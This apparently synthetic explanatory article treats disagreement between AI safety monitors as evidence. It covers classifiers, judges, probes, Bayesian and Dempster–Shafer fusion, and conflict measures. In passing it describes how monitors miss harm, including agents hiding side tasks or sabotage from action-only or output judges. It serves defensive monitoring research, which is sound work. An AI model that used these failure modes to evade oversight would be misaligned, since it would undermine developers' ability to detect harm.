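# Disagreement between evidence sources as a safety signal in AI monitoring

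## What AI monitors report and how they can disagree

An AI monitor is a system that examines an AI model's behaviour and returns a score or verdict, usually on whether a request, reply or action is harmful. Many models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages over long tasks with little supervision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended, which is why they are monitored while they run. A monitor can block a harmful step before it takes effect or send it to a person for review.

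Every monitor misses some harm and raises some false alarms, so developers often run several kinds at once. These monitors sometimes disagree, as when one flags a command and another passes it, and the developer then has to decide whether to let the command run. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers have given different answers about what to conclude when sources disagree.

### The kinds of monitor

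Monitors differ first in the information they receive. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a single run of a model with four variables: the prompt X, the written reasoning Z, the final answer or action O, and the property Y that the monitor should detect. A monitor is a rule that converts the information it receives into probabilities for Y. A prompt-only monitor receives only X, while others receive O or Z. The paper defines the value of the reasoning as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that has it, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that has only the prompt.

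The monitor's ability also matters. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, and a monitor that does not understand French. The monitor cannot extract any of the evidence, even though all of it is in the output.

An output classifier scores a model's text for some category of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The developers adjusted the thresholds at which the classifiers intervene, and the final version raised refusals by only 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which introduced exchange classifiers that evaluate a reply together with the request that prompted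 it.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions to look for harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, append the text in question to a detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and read the verdict from its reply. Other judges return a number, such as the suspicion score that the monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026) gives each sequence of an agent's actions. A sequence goes to a human supervisor only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on benign sequences so that no more than a chosen share of them will exceed it. A judge requires a second model call each time it runs, which becomes expensive for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

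Current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge can read that too. Guan and colleagues compare judges that see only the reasoning, judges that see only the tool calls, tool responses and final answer, and judges that see everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), monitoring the reasoning works best against harms that a model can cause only through complex reasoning, and it will miss harms that don't require such reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways this monitoring can fail: the reasoning may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to follow, or the monitor may get the answer wrong even though the reasoning states the information clearly.

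Some developers deliberately withhold the agent's reasoning from the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they execute. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationalisation ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could not sway the classifier, and removed tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. The classifier first answers yes or no, and reviews the same material with explicit reasoning only if the answer is yes. Anthropic extended this arrangement to its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

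A probe reads no text at all. It is a small classifier that takes as its input the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Since the model has computed them anyway, the probe adds little cost. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe *f* turns the activations *X* into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the verdict is "harmful" when

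σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ,

where *b* is a learned constant and τ is the threshold. The probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built has about 350,000 trainable parameters and gives a new score at every token. It can therefore raise an alarm halfway through a sentence.

An ensemble puts the same question to several models or classifiers and compares or combines their answers. Its members may differ only slightly. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same design vary a good deal depending on the random seed used in training. Judges can vary by prompt and underlying model, and even a single judge can vary between runs. To measure this, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) ran six monitors, built from three models with two prompts each, three times over the same data with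 random sampling switched on. Anyone comparing two monitors should know how much each one's results vary between runs.

### What a flag is worth

A monitor can err by flagging a safe action (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a harmful one (a miss). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In Anthropic's action classifier, the quick first stage flagged 8.5% of benign actions in real traffic and missed 6.6% of harmful ones in a separate set of 52 cases. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

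The chance that a flagged action is harmful depends on both these rates and the prior probability, meaning the probability of harm before any monitor has reported. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 16% of its 590 flags fall on harmful actions. Guan and colleagues warn that when a monitor is right 99% of the time on both harmful and safe cases, its flags still become less trustworthy as harm becomes rarer. At a prior of 1%, half of its flags would be false.

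The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the prior. It is the number of times more probable a report is if the action is harmful than if it is safe:

likelihood ratio = P(report | harmful) / P(report | safe).

For the monitor above, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The absence of a flag is also a report, with a ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99 after a flag, which is the same 16% probability.

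Many monitors return a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of harm only if the score is calibrated, so that about 95% of the actions with that score are harmful. Training does not guarantee this. Alfano and colleagues, for example, gave harmful and benign passages equal weight when they trained their probe. This is a sensible way to teach a probe to tell them apart, but a score that fits evenly weighted data is too high for traffic in which harm is rare. With even prior odds, 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, which at a prior of 1% gives a probability of about 16%. Researchers also speak of calibrating a threshold, which means choosing the cut-off that yields a given rate of false alarms. This does not make the scores themselves reliable as probabilities.

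### Four situations called disagreement

In the widest sense, sources disagree whenever their reports differ, but they conflict only when their reports support conclusions that cannot all be true. Treating every disagreement between monitors as a conflict causes much confusion.

The simplest disagreement is a pair of opposite verdicts. Suppose two judges get the same command and the same instruction to decide whether it will destroy data. If one returns yes and the other returns no, one of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise starts from people who take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as belief and disbelief.

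Often, though, the sources favor the same conclusion with different degrees of confidence. Suppose one probe scores an action at 0.55 and another scores it at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, both flag the action, so a log of verdicts shows no disagreement. With a threshold of 0.9, only the second probe flags it, and the log shows opposite verdicts. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 also produce opposite verdicts when the threshold is 0.5, even though they hardly differ. The number of disagreements therefore depends partly on the threshold. The scores themselves are comparable only if both monitors are calibrated, since 0.9 from one may be weaker evidence than 0.7 from another.

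A source may also give no verdict. Alfano and colleagues labelled their training data with a language-model judge that works through a branching series of policy questions. When an answer is uncertain, the judge can follow both branches, and it labels a passage harmful or safe only if every path it follows leads to the same label. Otherwise the passage stays unlabelled. Kramár and colleagues use a similar approach in a live system, a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a probe score at or below the lower threshold as safe and a score at or above the upper one as harmful. It sends anything in between to a language model, which takes more compute than the probe, for the verdict.

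A report can also be missing because the monitor did not respond in time. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software for running probes inside a live service. An operator can set a time limit and choose what happens when a probe exceeds it. The request proceeds under a fail-open rule and stops under a fail-closed rule. In either case, a later stage that records only whether the request went through cannot distinguish the missing report from a real one.

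A missing verdict from one monitor does not count as disagreement with another monitor's report, because it does not contradict that report, although philosophers do count a person who suspends judgement as disagreeing with a person who believes. A missing verdict indicates a lack of evidence either way. This is different from having evidence that points both ways, but a score of 0.5 alone could mean either.

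In the remaining situation, which is the easiest to mistake for conflict, the sources measure different things. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, a monitor that scores the request reports harm, a monitor that scores the reply reports none, and both are right. Alfano and colleagues label each passage of a conversation separately for this reason. An agent's reasoning and actions can differ in the same way. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* reports cases in which an agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no evidence of it. A monitor that checks only actions and passes such a run is correct about those actions.

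A single verdict can combine the answers to two questions. Anthropic's action classifier judges both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite a project's shared history, but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. A second monitor built only to detect destructive commands would have flagged that command. The two monitors would then appear to disagree about the danger, even though both had identified it.

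### Two monitors and 10,000 actions

In a simplified example, two monitors check the same 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. Both use the same definition of harm and classify every action as harmful or safe, so they disagree only when one flags an action and the other doesn't. Each flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. These round numbers are plausible, since Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations.

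We also assume that among harmful actions, a flag from one monitor does not change the chance of a flag from the other, and that the same is true among safe actions. Real monitors often share errors, but this independence lets us multiply the two monitors' probabilities within each group.

Of the 100 harmful actions, both monitors flag a share of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or 90.25 actions, and both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 of an action. They disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5 actions, because either monitor can be the one that flags. Each monitor flags a safe action with probability 0.05 and passes it with probability 0.95. Of the 9,900 safe actions, both monitors therefore flag 0.0025 (24.75 actions), neither flags 0.9025 (8,934.75), and they disagree on 0.095 (940.5). The fractional counts are averages over many batches of 10,000 actions.

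| Reports | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 90.25 | 24.75 | 115 |
| They disagree | 9.5 | 940.5 | 950 |
| Neither flags | 0.25 | 8,934.75 | 8,935 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The top and bottom rows are easy to act on. If a developer blocks only the actions that both monitors flag, it stops 90.25 harmful actions and 24.75 safe ones. If it also blocks the disputed actions, it stops 99.75 of the 100 harmful actions, but the number of safe actions stopped rises to 965.25, about 39 times as many.

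The 950 disputed actions raise two questions. The first is how a developer should combine the conflicting reports into a single probability of harm, a step that engineers call fusion. The second is whether, whatever that probability is, the conflict itself is a reason to restrict the model by holding the action for review, blocking it or taking away some of the model's permissions.

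## Bayesian fusion and its tests for conflicting evidence

Bayes's rule handles several reports by repeated multiplication. If the monitors' errors are independent, as in the example of 10,000 actions, each report contributes its own likelihood ratio (LR):

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂.

For the two monitors in that example, a flag has a ratio of 19 and a clear, meaning a report of no harm, has a ratio of 1/19. When one monitor flags an action and the other clears it, the two ratios multiply to 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, so the probability of harm is 1%, the same as if nobody had monitored the action. The counts also give 1%, since 9.5 of the 950 disputed actions are harmful.

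A disputed action is still roughly 350 times as likely to be harmful as one that both monitors clear. Both monitors clear about 89% of all actions, so this is the typical case, and only about 0.003% of those actions are harmful.

The ratios cancel exactly only because each monitor's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. Anthropic's two-stage action classifier has unequal rates, with 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms. If those rates held here, a flag from the classifier would have a likelihood ratio of about 208, and a clear would have a ratio of about 0.17. Suppose a developer pairs it with one of the two monitors from the example. When the classifier flags and the other monitor clears, the probability of harm is about 10%. When the classifier clears and the other monitor flags, it is about 3%. Both probabilities are higher than the 1% prior, but they differ, so a log that records only "monitors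 disagreed" leaves out which monitor flagged, and that is needed to apply Bayes's rule.

### Averaging the monitors' opinions

A developer who has each monitor's probability of harm, but not its error rates, might simply average the probabilities. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. With weights that sum to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

A logarithmic pool raises each source's probability for an outcome to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results across sources, and rescales the products so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the sources' odds.

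In the example, a calibrated monitor assigns a 16.1% probability of harm to an action it flags and about 0.05% to one it clears. When one monitor flags an action and the other clears it, the linear pool is 8.1%, which would mean 77 harmful actions among the 950 disputed ones instead of 9.5. The logarithmic pool gives odds of √(19/99 × 1/1,881) = 1/99, or a probability of 1%, which is correct, but it is much less accurate when the monitors agree.

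| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 16.1% | 16.1% | 78.5% |
| They disagree | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither flags | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.003% |

When both monitors give 16.1%, the two pools also return 16.1%, because each is an average. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe this property, unanimity preservation, as natural if the aim is to represent everyone's opinion fairly, but open to doubt if the aim is to be right. Two independent flags are stronger evidence than one, but the average of two equal probabilities is no higher than either.

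The argument for linear pooling is that, when there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pools are the only rules that preserve unanimity and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the individual probabilities of that event. Dietrich and List consider this a good argument for a committee that owes each member a say, but they do not think it shows that the result reflects the evidence. A developer has no such obligation to its monitors, so the argument for committees does not apply to them.

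The choice between averaging and multiplying depends on whether the sources have the same information. Suppose both sources receive the same new evidence, with likelihood L. Each multiplies its probabilities by L, so a logarithmic pool with weights w₁ and w₂ contains L raised to the power w₁ + w₂. If the weights sum to 1, the evidence counts once, and updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. This property is called external Bayesianity, and *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) derives the half-and-half weights for two equally treated sources from it. Plain multiplication sets both weights to 1, which would count the shared evidence twice. It is the right rule when each source has received different evidence, because both pieces should then count in full.

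*LLM-Prior* (2025) uses external Bayesianity to argue for the logarithmic pool when merging probability distributions that language-model agents produce from their own local contexts. By Dietrich and List's reasoning, this pool would suit agents whose contexts largely overlap, but multiplying the distributions would be better for agents that have read different documents and so hold private information.

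Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend the multiplicative rule

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

on the ground that the order in which opinions arrive then makes no difference. With opinions of 0.4 and 0.8, it gives about 0.73, where splitting the difference gives 0.6. Repeatedly splitting the difference does depend on order: someone who starts at 0.4 and hears 0.8 and then 0.2 ends at 0.4, but hearing 0.2 first leads to 0.55.

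Applying the multiplicative rule directly to the monitors' 16.1% and 0.05% gives about 0.01%, a hundredth of the correct 1%. Each monitor's probability already includes the 1% prior, so multiplying them counts the prior twice. Dividing the combined odds by the prior odds once corrects the error. A developer who multiplies calibrated scores without this correction will believe that disputed actions are almost certainly safe.

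When probabilities are multiplied, a single source can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. A linear pool doesn't allow this, because the average stays above zero if any other source with some weight gives the outcome a chance. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool. A veto is useful if the outcome is a bad action that any source may forbid, but dangerous if the outcome is "this action is harmful" and one overconfident monitor rules it out. Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to Bayesian fusion, relies on vetoes of this kind.

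A single pooled number does not show whether the sources disagreed, whichever pooling method the developer uses. The documentation for *bayprior* (2026), software that turns experts' judgements into prior distributions, recommends checking how much those distributions overlap. If the overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement, which the analyst should report separately.

### A monitor that may be stuck

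The model so far assumes that both monitors work as specified and that they disagree by chance. But one of them may have broken, and a Bayesian can add this possibility to the model as another unknown. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey 2013, first presented in 1991) calls such a possibility a rebuttal, meaning a condition under which the probabilities assumed for a variable no longer apply. In the simplest version, when a rebuttal holds, the variable no longer depends on its causes. A stuck monitor fits this version because its answer no longer depends on whether the action is harmful.

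Suppose the first monitor flags an action and the second clears it, and there is a 5% chance that the second is stuck on "clear". The second monitor clears a harmful action if it is working and misses the harm (0.95 × 0.05) or if it is stuck (0.05), for a total probability of 0.0975. It clears a safe action with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.9525. The likelihood ratio for a "clear" result is therefore 0.0975/0.9525, or about 1/9.8 instead of 1/19. Multiplying this by the flag's likelihood ratio of 19 gives 1.94. The odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 1.94:99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

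The same reports also bear on the fault. If the second monitor is stuck, this pair of reports occurs whenever the first monitor flags, which has probability 0.059. If it is working, the pair has probability 0.0475. The ratio is 1.24, which raises the chance that the second monitor is stuck from 5% to about 6.1%. Out of 10,000 actions, the first monitor flags and the second clears about 481:

| Second monitor | Harmful | Safe | Total |
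|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 4.51 | 446.74 | 451.25 |
| Stuck | 4.75 | 24.75 | 29.50 |
| Total | 9.26 | 471.49 | 480.75 |

The fault let through more than half of the harmful actions in this group, but the disagreement between monitors is weak evidence of the fault. A working monitor clears 94% of all actions, so a clearance is unsurprising, even for an action that another monitor flagged.

The opposite fault, a monitor stuck on "flag", is much easier to detect. Suppose instead that the second monitor is reliable and there is a 5% chance that the first is stuck this way. After the same two reports, the chance that the first monitor is stuck rises to 51%, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.5%. The fault shows up almost at once because flags are rare. A monitor that never flags lets harm through, and it looks much like a working monitor with nothing to report.

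If the fault persists, repeated disagreements can help show that a monitor is stuck. Each time the possibly stuck monitor clears an action that a reliable first monitor flagged, the odds that it is stuck grow by a factor of 1.24. After it clears 14 flagged actions in a row, it is more likely to be stuck than working. Disagreement over many actions is therefore better evidence about a monitor than a single disagreement is about an action.

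The method's weakness is that someone must anticipate each fault and give it a probability. The builders of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disease, tried to cover unexpected cases with catch-all "other" states. In *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) point out that nobody can say how likely a symptom is under "other" without knowing what "other" stands for. In practice, the builders entered conflicting data and adjusted the probabilities until the "other" states responded appropriately.

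### Measuring conflict without a list of faults

Jensen and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no such list. For findings x to y, they define

conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ].

The numerator is the probability the findings would have if they were independent, and the denominator is their joint probability under the model. Findings with a common cause should occur together more often than independent findings would, which makes the measure negative. A positive value means that the combination is less likely under the model than it would be if the findings were independent, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the two probabilities.

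In their example, Mr. Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes sometimes set off, so he has installed a seismometer that he can read from his office. It shows 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations and 2 for large ones, including those of a person walking around the house. Dr. Watson telephones to say that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows 0. In the model, the seismometer shows 0 at most 1% of the time when there is a burglar or an earthquake. When there is neither, it shows 0 in 97% of cases, but then the alarm has no obvious cause. Bayesian updating still produces ordinary-looking probabilities for burglary and earthquake, and the conflict can't be seen from them. The conflict measure is 4.5, which means the two findings are about 23 times less probable together than they would be if they were unrelated.

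The measure also exposed a real mistake. Jensen and colleagues asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the part of MUNIN that covers a muscle of the thumb, for a complete set of findings from a healthy patient. The conflict came out at 23.3, which means that, under the model, the combination was about ten million times less likely than if the findings were independent. The total is exactly the sum of the conflict between groups of findings and the conflict within each group, so the researchers could trace it through the network to the findings that clashed. Andreassen then realised that he had given an amplitude of 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict was −1.5.

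Jensen and colleagues gave only an intuitive reason for using zero as the dividing line, and Laskey showed that this threshold is unreliable. In Laskey's counterexample, two findings with three possible values each are so weakly related that the measure is positive 55% of the time, even though the model is correct. Those positive values are tiny, however, and Laskey proved that large ones are rare. If the model is correct, the probability of a conflict above K bits is less than 2⁻ᴷ. This is because the ratio inside the logarithm averages at most 1 under the model's own predictions, so it can exceed 2ᴷ at most a 2⁻ᴷ share of the time. A correct model would produce a conflict above 4.5 less than 4.4% of the time, and one above 23.3 less than once in ten million cases.

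This gives a developer a threshold with a known maximum rate of false alarms. If the model is correct, an alert set at 5 bits would go off on fewer than 313 of 10,000 actions on average. The two monitors in the example will never trigger it. A flag from one has probability 0.059 and a clear from the other has probability 0.941, which multiply to 0.0555. The two reports occur together with probability 0.0475, so the conflict is only log₂(0.0555/0.0475) = 0.22 bits. The score is low because monitors with 5% error rates routinely disagree. It depends on how reliable the model assumes the monitors are, and if each were wrong on only 0.1% of harmful actions and 0.1% of safe ones, the same two reports would score 3.4 bits.

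A high value can also come from a rare event that the model covers perfectly well. To test a candidate explanation H, Jensen and colleagues add it to the findings and see whether the conflict disappears:

conf(x, …, y, H) = conf(x, …, y) − log₂ [ P(H | x, …, y) / P(H) ].

A hypothesis H explains the conflict away if the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence raises H's probability is larger than the original conflict. In an extended version of Mr. Holmes's model, a flood has a prior probability of one in a thousand. The alarm and the seismometer reading raise that probability by a factor of about 48, or 5.6 bits, which exceeds the original conflict of 4.5 bits. But the flood is still only about 5% likely. When Mr. Holmes then looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability rises to 84%.

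The stuck monitor passes the same test as an explanation, with even weaker support. The disputed reports raise the log probability of the fault by 0.30 bits, which exceeds the conflict of 0.21 in the model that includes the fault, but the monitor is still 94% likely to be working. Passing the test shows that an explanation is worth checking, as Mr. Holmes did at the window. A developer could check this one by sending the second monitor an action known to be harmful. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013), which Laskey first published in 1990, also treats high conflict as a reason to construct alternative models and decide whether to keep the current one.

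### An alarm for a power plant

Among these works, the largest practical trial of the measure took place at a coal-fired power station. Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, set out to build an alarm for a Danish energy consortium, but the engineers could not list the possible faults or predict how each would affect the sensor readings. Faults were also too rare for a model to learn them from data. AI developers similarly have plenty of ordinary traffic but few recorded cases of serious misbehaviour.

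The researchers therefore modelled normal operation only. Their database held 9,600 cases, each with 87 simultaneous signals, recorded while the plant ran normally at 90–100% of capacity. They reduced every signal to three levels and used a program to learn a network of the dependencies between signals. The method would compute the conflict among the readings at every time step, for example once a second, and raise an alert when the conflict becomes positive.

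They then ran the system on recordings of faults, without knowing when the faults had begun. In one recording, a pipe feeding coal into the plant clogged. The conflict was positive from observation 1,136 onward, and the engineers later said that the pipe had clogged between observations 1,100 and 1,144. In another, a temperature sensor was faulty, and the measure correctly showed that the fault was present from the start.

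Locating a fault was harder than detecting it. The program removed one reading at a time, always the one whose removal reduced the conflict most, until the conflict fell below a threshold. For the clogged pipe, this method pointed to the sensor for the coal's water content. The pipe had no sensor of its own, and the engineers agreed that the water reading was the best available explanation for the mismatch in the energy balance. A set of AI monitors has the same limitation, because the monitor that disagrees most with the others may be working correctly and simply be the closest to a problem that none of them measures.

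The measure also fluctuated during normal changes in the plant's operation. In the clogged-pipe recording, this happened between about observations 700 and 780, when the plant briefly lowered its load from 99% to 84% and then raised it again.

A second trial, on simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors, revealed a more serious problem. The researchers simulated leaks, failing motors and fouled cooling, and the conflict stayed negative throughout. Large faults showed up only as jumps from one negative level to another, and small faults barely showed at all. The cause is the same splitting property that made it possible to trace the wrong value in MUNIN. For two groups of readings A and B,

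total conflict = conflict between A and B + conflict within A + conflict within B.

Sensors that are normally correlated contribute large negative amounts to the total, which can outweigh a real conflict between the groups. For example, suppose an AI developer runs three identical copies of a probe that flags 5.9% of actions. When all three flag, their agreement contributes 2 × log₂ 0.059, or about −8.2 bits. If a judge then contradicted the probes by 8 bits, the total would still be negative, even though a correct model would produce a conflict that large less than once in 256 cases.

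Kim and Valtorta's *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013, first published in 1995) gives a small medical example. Its invented network links a palpable lump mainly to women and diabetes mainly to men. A patient with both has a positive conflict of about 0.46 bits. Adding a positive X-ray, which goes naturally with the lump, lowers the measure to −0.77, although the odd combination is still there. This measure compares the network with the assumption that the findings are independent. Kim and Valtorta propose comparing it instead with a simpler model that keeps the diseases and symptoms but leaves out background factors such as age and gender. For this patient, the new measure is positive. They tested it only on small examples, and someone still has to decide which factors to leave out.

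*On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) keeps the original conflict measure and looks for sudden changes in it. The method estimates the measure's mean and variance from the last few values and again from an earlier stretch, then checks which estimate better fits the newest values. The resulting score rose when the pipe clogged, but it also rose when the load changed, and it depended heavily on the number of past values used. The lesson for AI monitoring is to compute the conflict between groups of similar monitors separately instead of relying on one total.

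### When one source should give way

The methods above mostly concern yes-or-no reports. When sources estimate a quantity, their estimates can differ by any amount, and the assumed shape of their error distributions determines how the conflict is resolved.

Suppose a judge that reads an agent's output rates the damage an action could do at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a probe rates it at 80, each with a standard deviation of 5. If both errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes's rule gives a combined estimate of 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. This estimate is more certain than either rating, even though 50 is six standard deviations from each and so very improbable given either one alone. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) call such a compromise unrealistic in their review *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, which surveys fifty years of work on models that avoid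 it.

The alternative is to give at least one source a heavy-tailed distribution, which falls off slowly enough to leave some probability for very large errors. The usual choice is the Student distribution. It is equivalent to a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads, so it allows for the possibility that a source is less accurate than stated, much as the fault variable allows for a stuck monitor.

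If the judge's distribution stays normal and the probe's becomes a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, the most probable value is about 22, so the probe's report has little influence. When the probe reports 30 instead of 80, the most probable value is 25, the same as under the normal model. The heavy tail therefore makes little difference to ordinary disagreement but has more effect as the gap widens. O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs that the less favoured source loses all or part of its influence as the conflict grows without limit, but they caution that these results do not cover models as complex as those in routine use.

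A developer can also test for the conflict before choosing what to discard. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* splits the evidence about a quantity into two independent groups, works out what each group implies alone, and calculates how surprising the difference is. Its examples include estimates of HIV prevalence combined from many indirect sources. The judge and the probe differ by 60 points, about 8.5 times the standard deviation that their stated errors imply for that difference, so at least one of the stated errors is wrong.

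Neither the test nor the heavy-tailed model can identify which one. Assigning the Student distribution to the judge instead of the probe moves the answer from 22 to 78. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) notes that such models resolve conflicts in favour of the sources that the modeller believes are more credible. If both sources get the same heavy tails, the result has two peaks, one near 20 and one near 80. This result represents the conflict most faithfully, but it leaves the decision to whoever has to act.

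How completely a model rejects a conflicting source depends on the exact shape of the distribution's tails. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) studies priors that conflict with the data. Student tails remove only part of a distant prior's influence. The prior's location drops out, but the prior still affects how uncertain the final estimates are. A distribution that matches the normal in the middle but has even heavier tails removes all of the prior's influence. Both fail when a prior is only moderately wrong but has a very small stated error, which shrinks even a heavy-tailed distribution towards a single point. Gagnon handles that case with tails that do not fall off at all. An overconfident monitor is similarly hard to overrule because its stated error is small.

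Gagnon assumes throughout that the data can be trusted and the prior cannot, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Heavy tails help most when a similar assumption holds. For example, if a probe occasionally produces nonsense after a software update while the judge has a long record of accurate ratings, discarding the probe's extreme reports improves the estimate.

Heavy-tailed models do harm when the extreme report is the correct one. An agent that conceals sabotage may produce output that looks routine to the judge, which rates it 20, while its activations differ sharply from their usual pattern and lead the probe to rate it 80. The probe is then right, and the ratings differ because of the concealment. A developer who blocks every action rated above 40 would stop this one using the crude normal model, which gives a combined rating of 50, but would allow it using the heavy-tailed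 model, which gives 22. Under the heavy-tailed model, a still higher rating from the probe would have even less influence.

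## Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's counterexample

A probability of 0.5 does not show whether a monitor found no evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by letting a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. Shafer later recalled that AI researchers discovered the theory in 1981, when three papers at a Vancouver conference proposed it for reasoning under uncertainty. Engineers now use it to identify targets, diagnose faults and combine classifiers.

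### Belief in sets of possibilities

The theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For a monitored action, the list might contain only "harmful" and "safe". A mass function *m* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every set of possibilities, and the numbers sum to 1. The empty set gets 0 because something on the list must be true. Mass on a set is evidence that the truth lies somewhere in that set, with no indication of where. Mass on the whole list therefore represents the source's ignorance.

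Suppose a probe examines a command and assigns 0.6 to "harmful" and 0.4 to "don't know". It assigns nothing to "safe" because it detected no evidence that the command is safe. A Bayesian probe that assigned 0.6 to "harmful" would have to assign the other 0.4 to "safe".

Two sums turn the masses into bounds. The belief in a set A adds up all the mass that must fall within A, and the plausibility of A adds up all the mass that could:

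Bel(A) = sum of *m*(B) over every non-empty B contained in A,

Pl(A) = sum of *m*(B) over every B that shares a member with A.

*Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability. For the probe, harm has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. A monitor that timed out would put all its mass on "don't know", giving harm a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A monitor with equally strong evidence on both sides could put 0.5 on each answer, and both bounds for harm would be 0.5.

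Someone who has to act may still want a single number. The usual choice is the pignistic (betting) probability, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members. The probe's betting probability of harm is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. This number depends on how the developer lists the possibilities. Under complete ignorance, "harmful" gets 1/2 if the list has two entries and 1/3 if it has three.

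### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions by multiplying every mass from one source by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the possibilities that the two sets have in common. In the example, a judge examines the same command, puts 0.3 on "safe" and leaves 0.7 on "don't know":

| | Judge: safe (0.3) | Judge: don't know (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: harmful (0.6) | nothing in common, 0.18 | harmful, 0.42 |
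| Probe: don't know (0.4) | safe, 0.12 | don't know, 0.28 |

"Harmful" and "safe" have nothing in common, so the 0.18 has nowhere to go. The sum of all such products is the conflict mass κ. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − κ, so that the masses sum to 1 again:

*m*(A) = [ sum of *m*₁(B) × *m*₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A ] / (1 − κ).

Dividing by 0.82 gives about 0.51 for "harmful", 0.15 for "safe" and 0.34 for "don't know". The judge's weak evidence lowered the belief in harm from 0.6 to 0.51. The order of the sources doesn't affect the result. Neither does a source that puts everything on "don't know", so a monitor that timed out can be represented this way. If κ is 1, the result is undefined because the rule would divide by zero.

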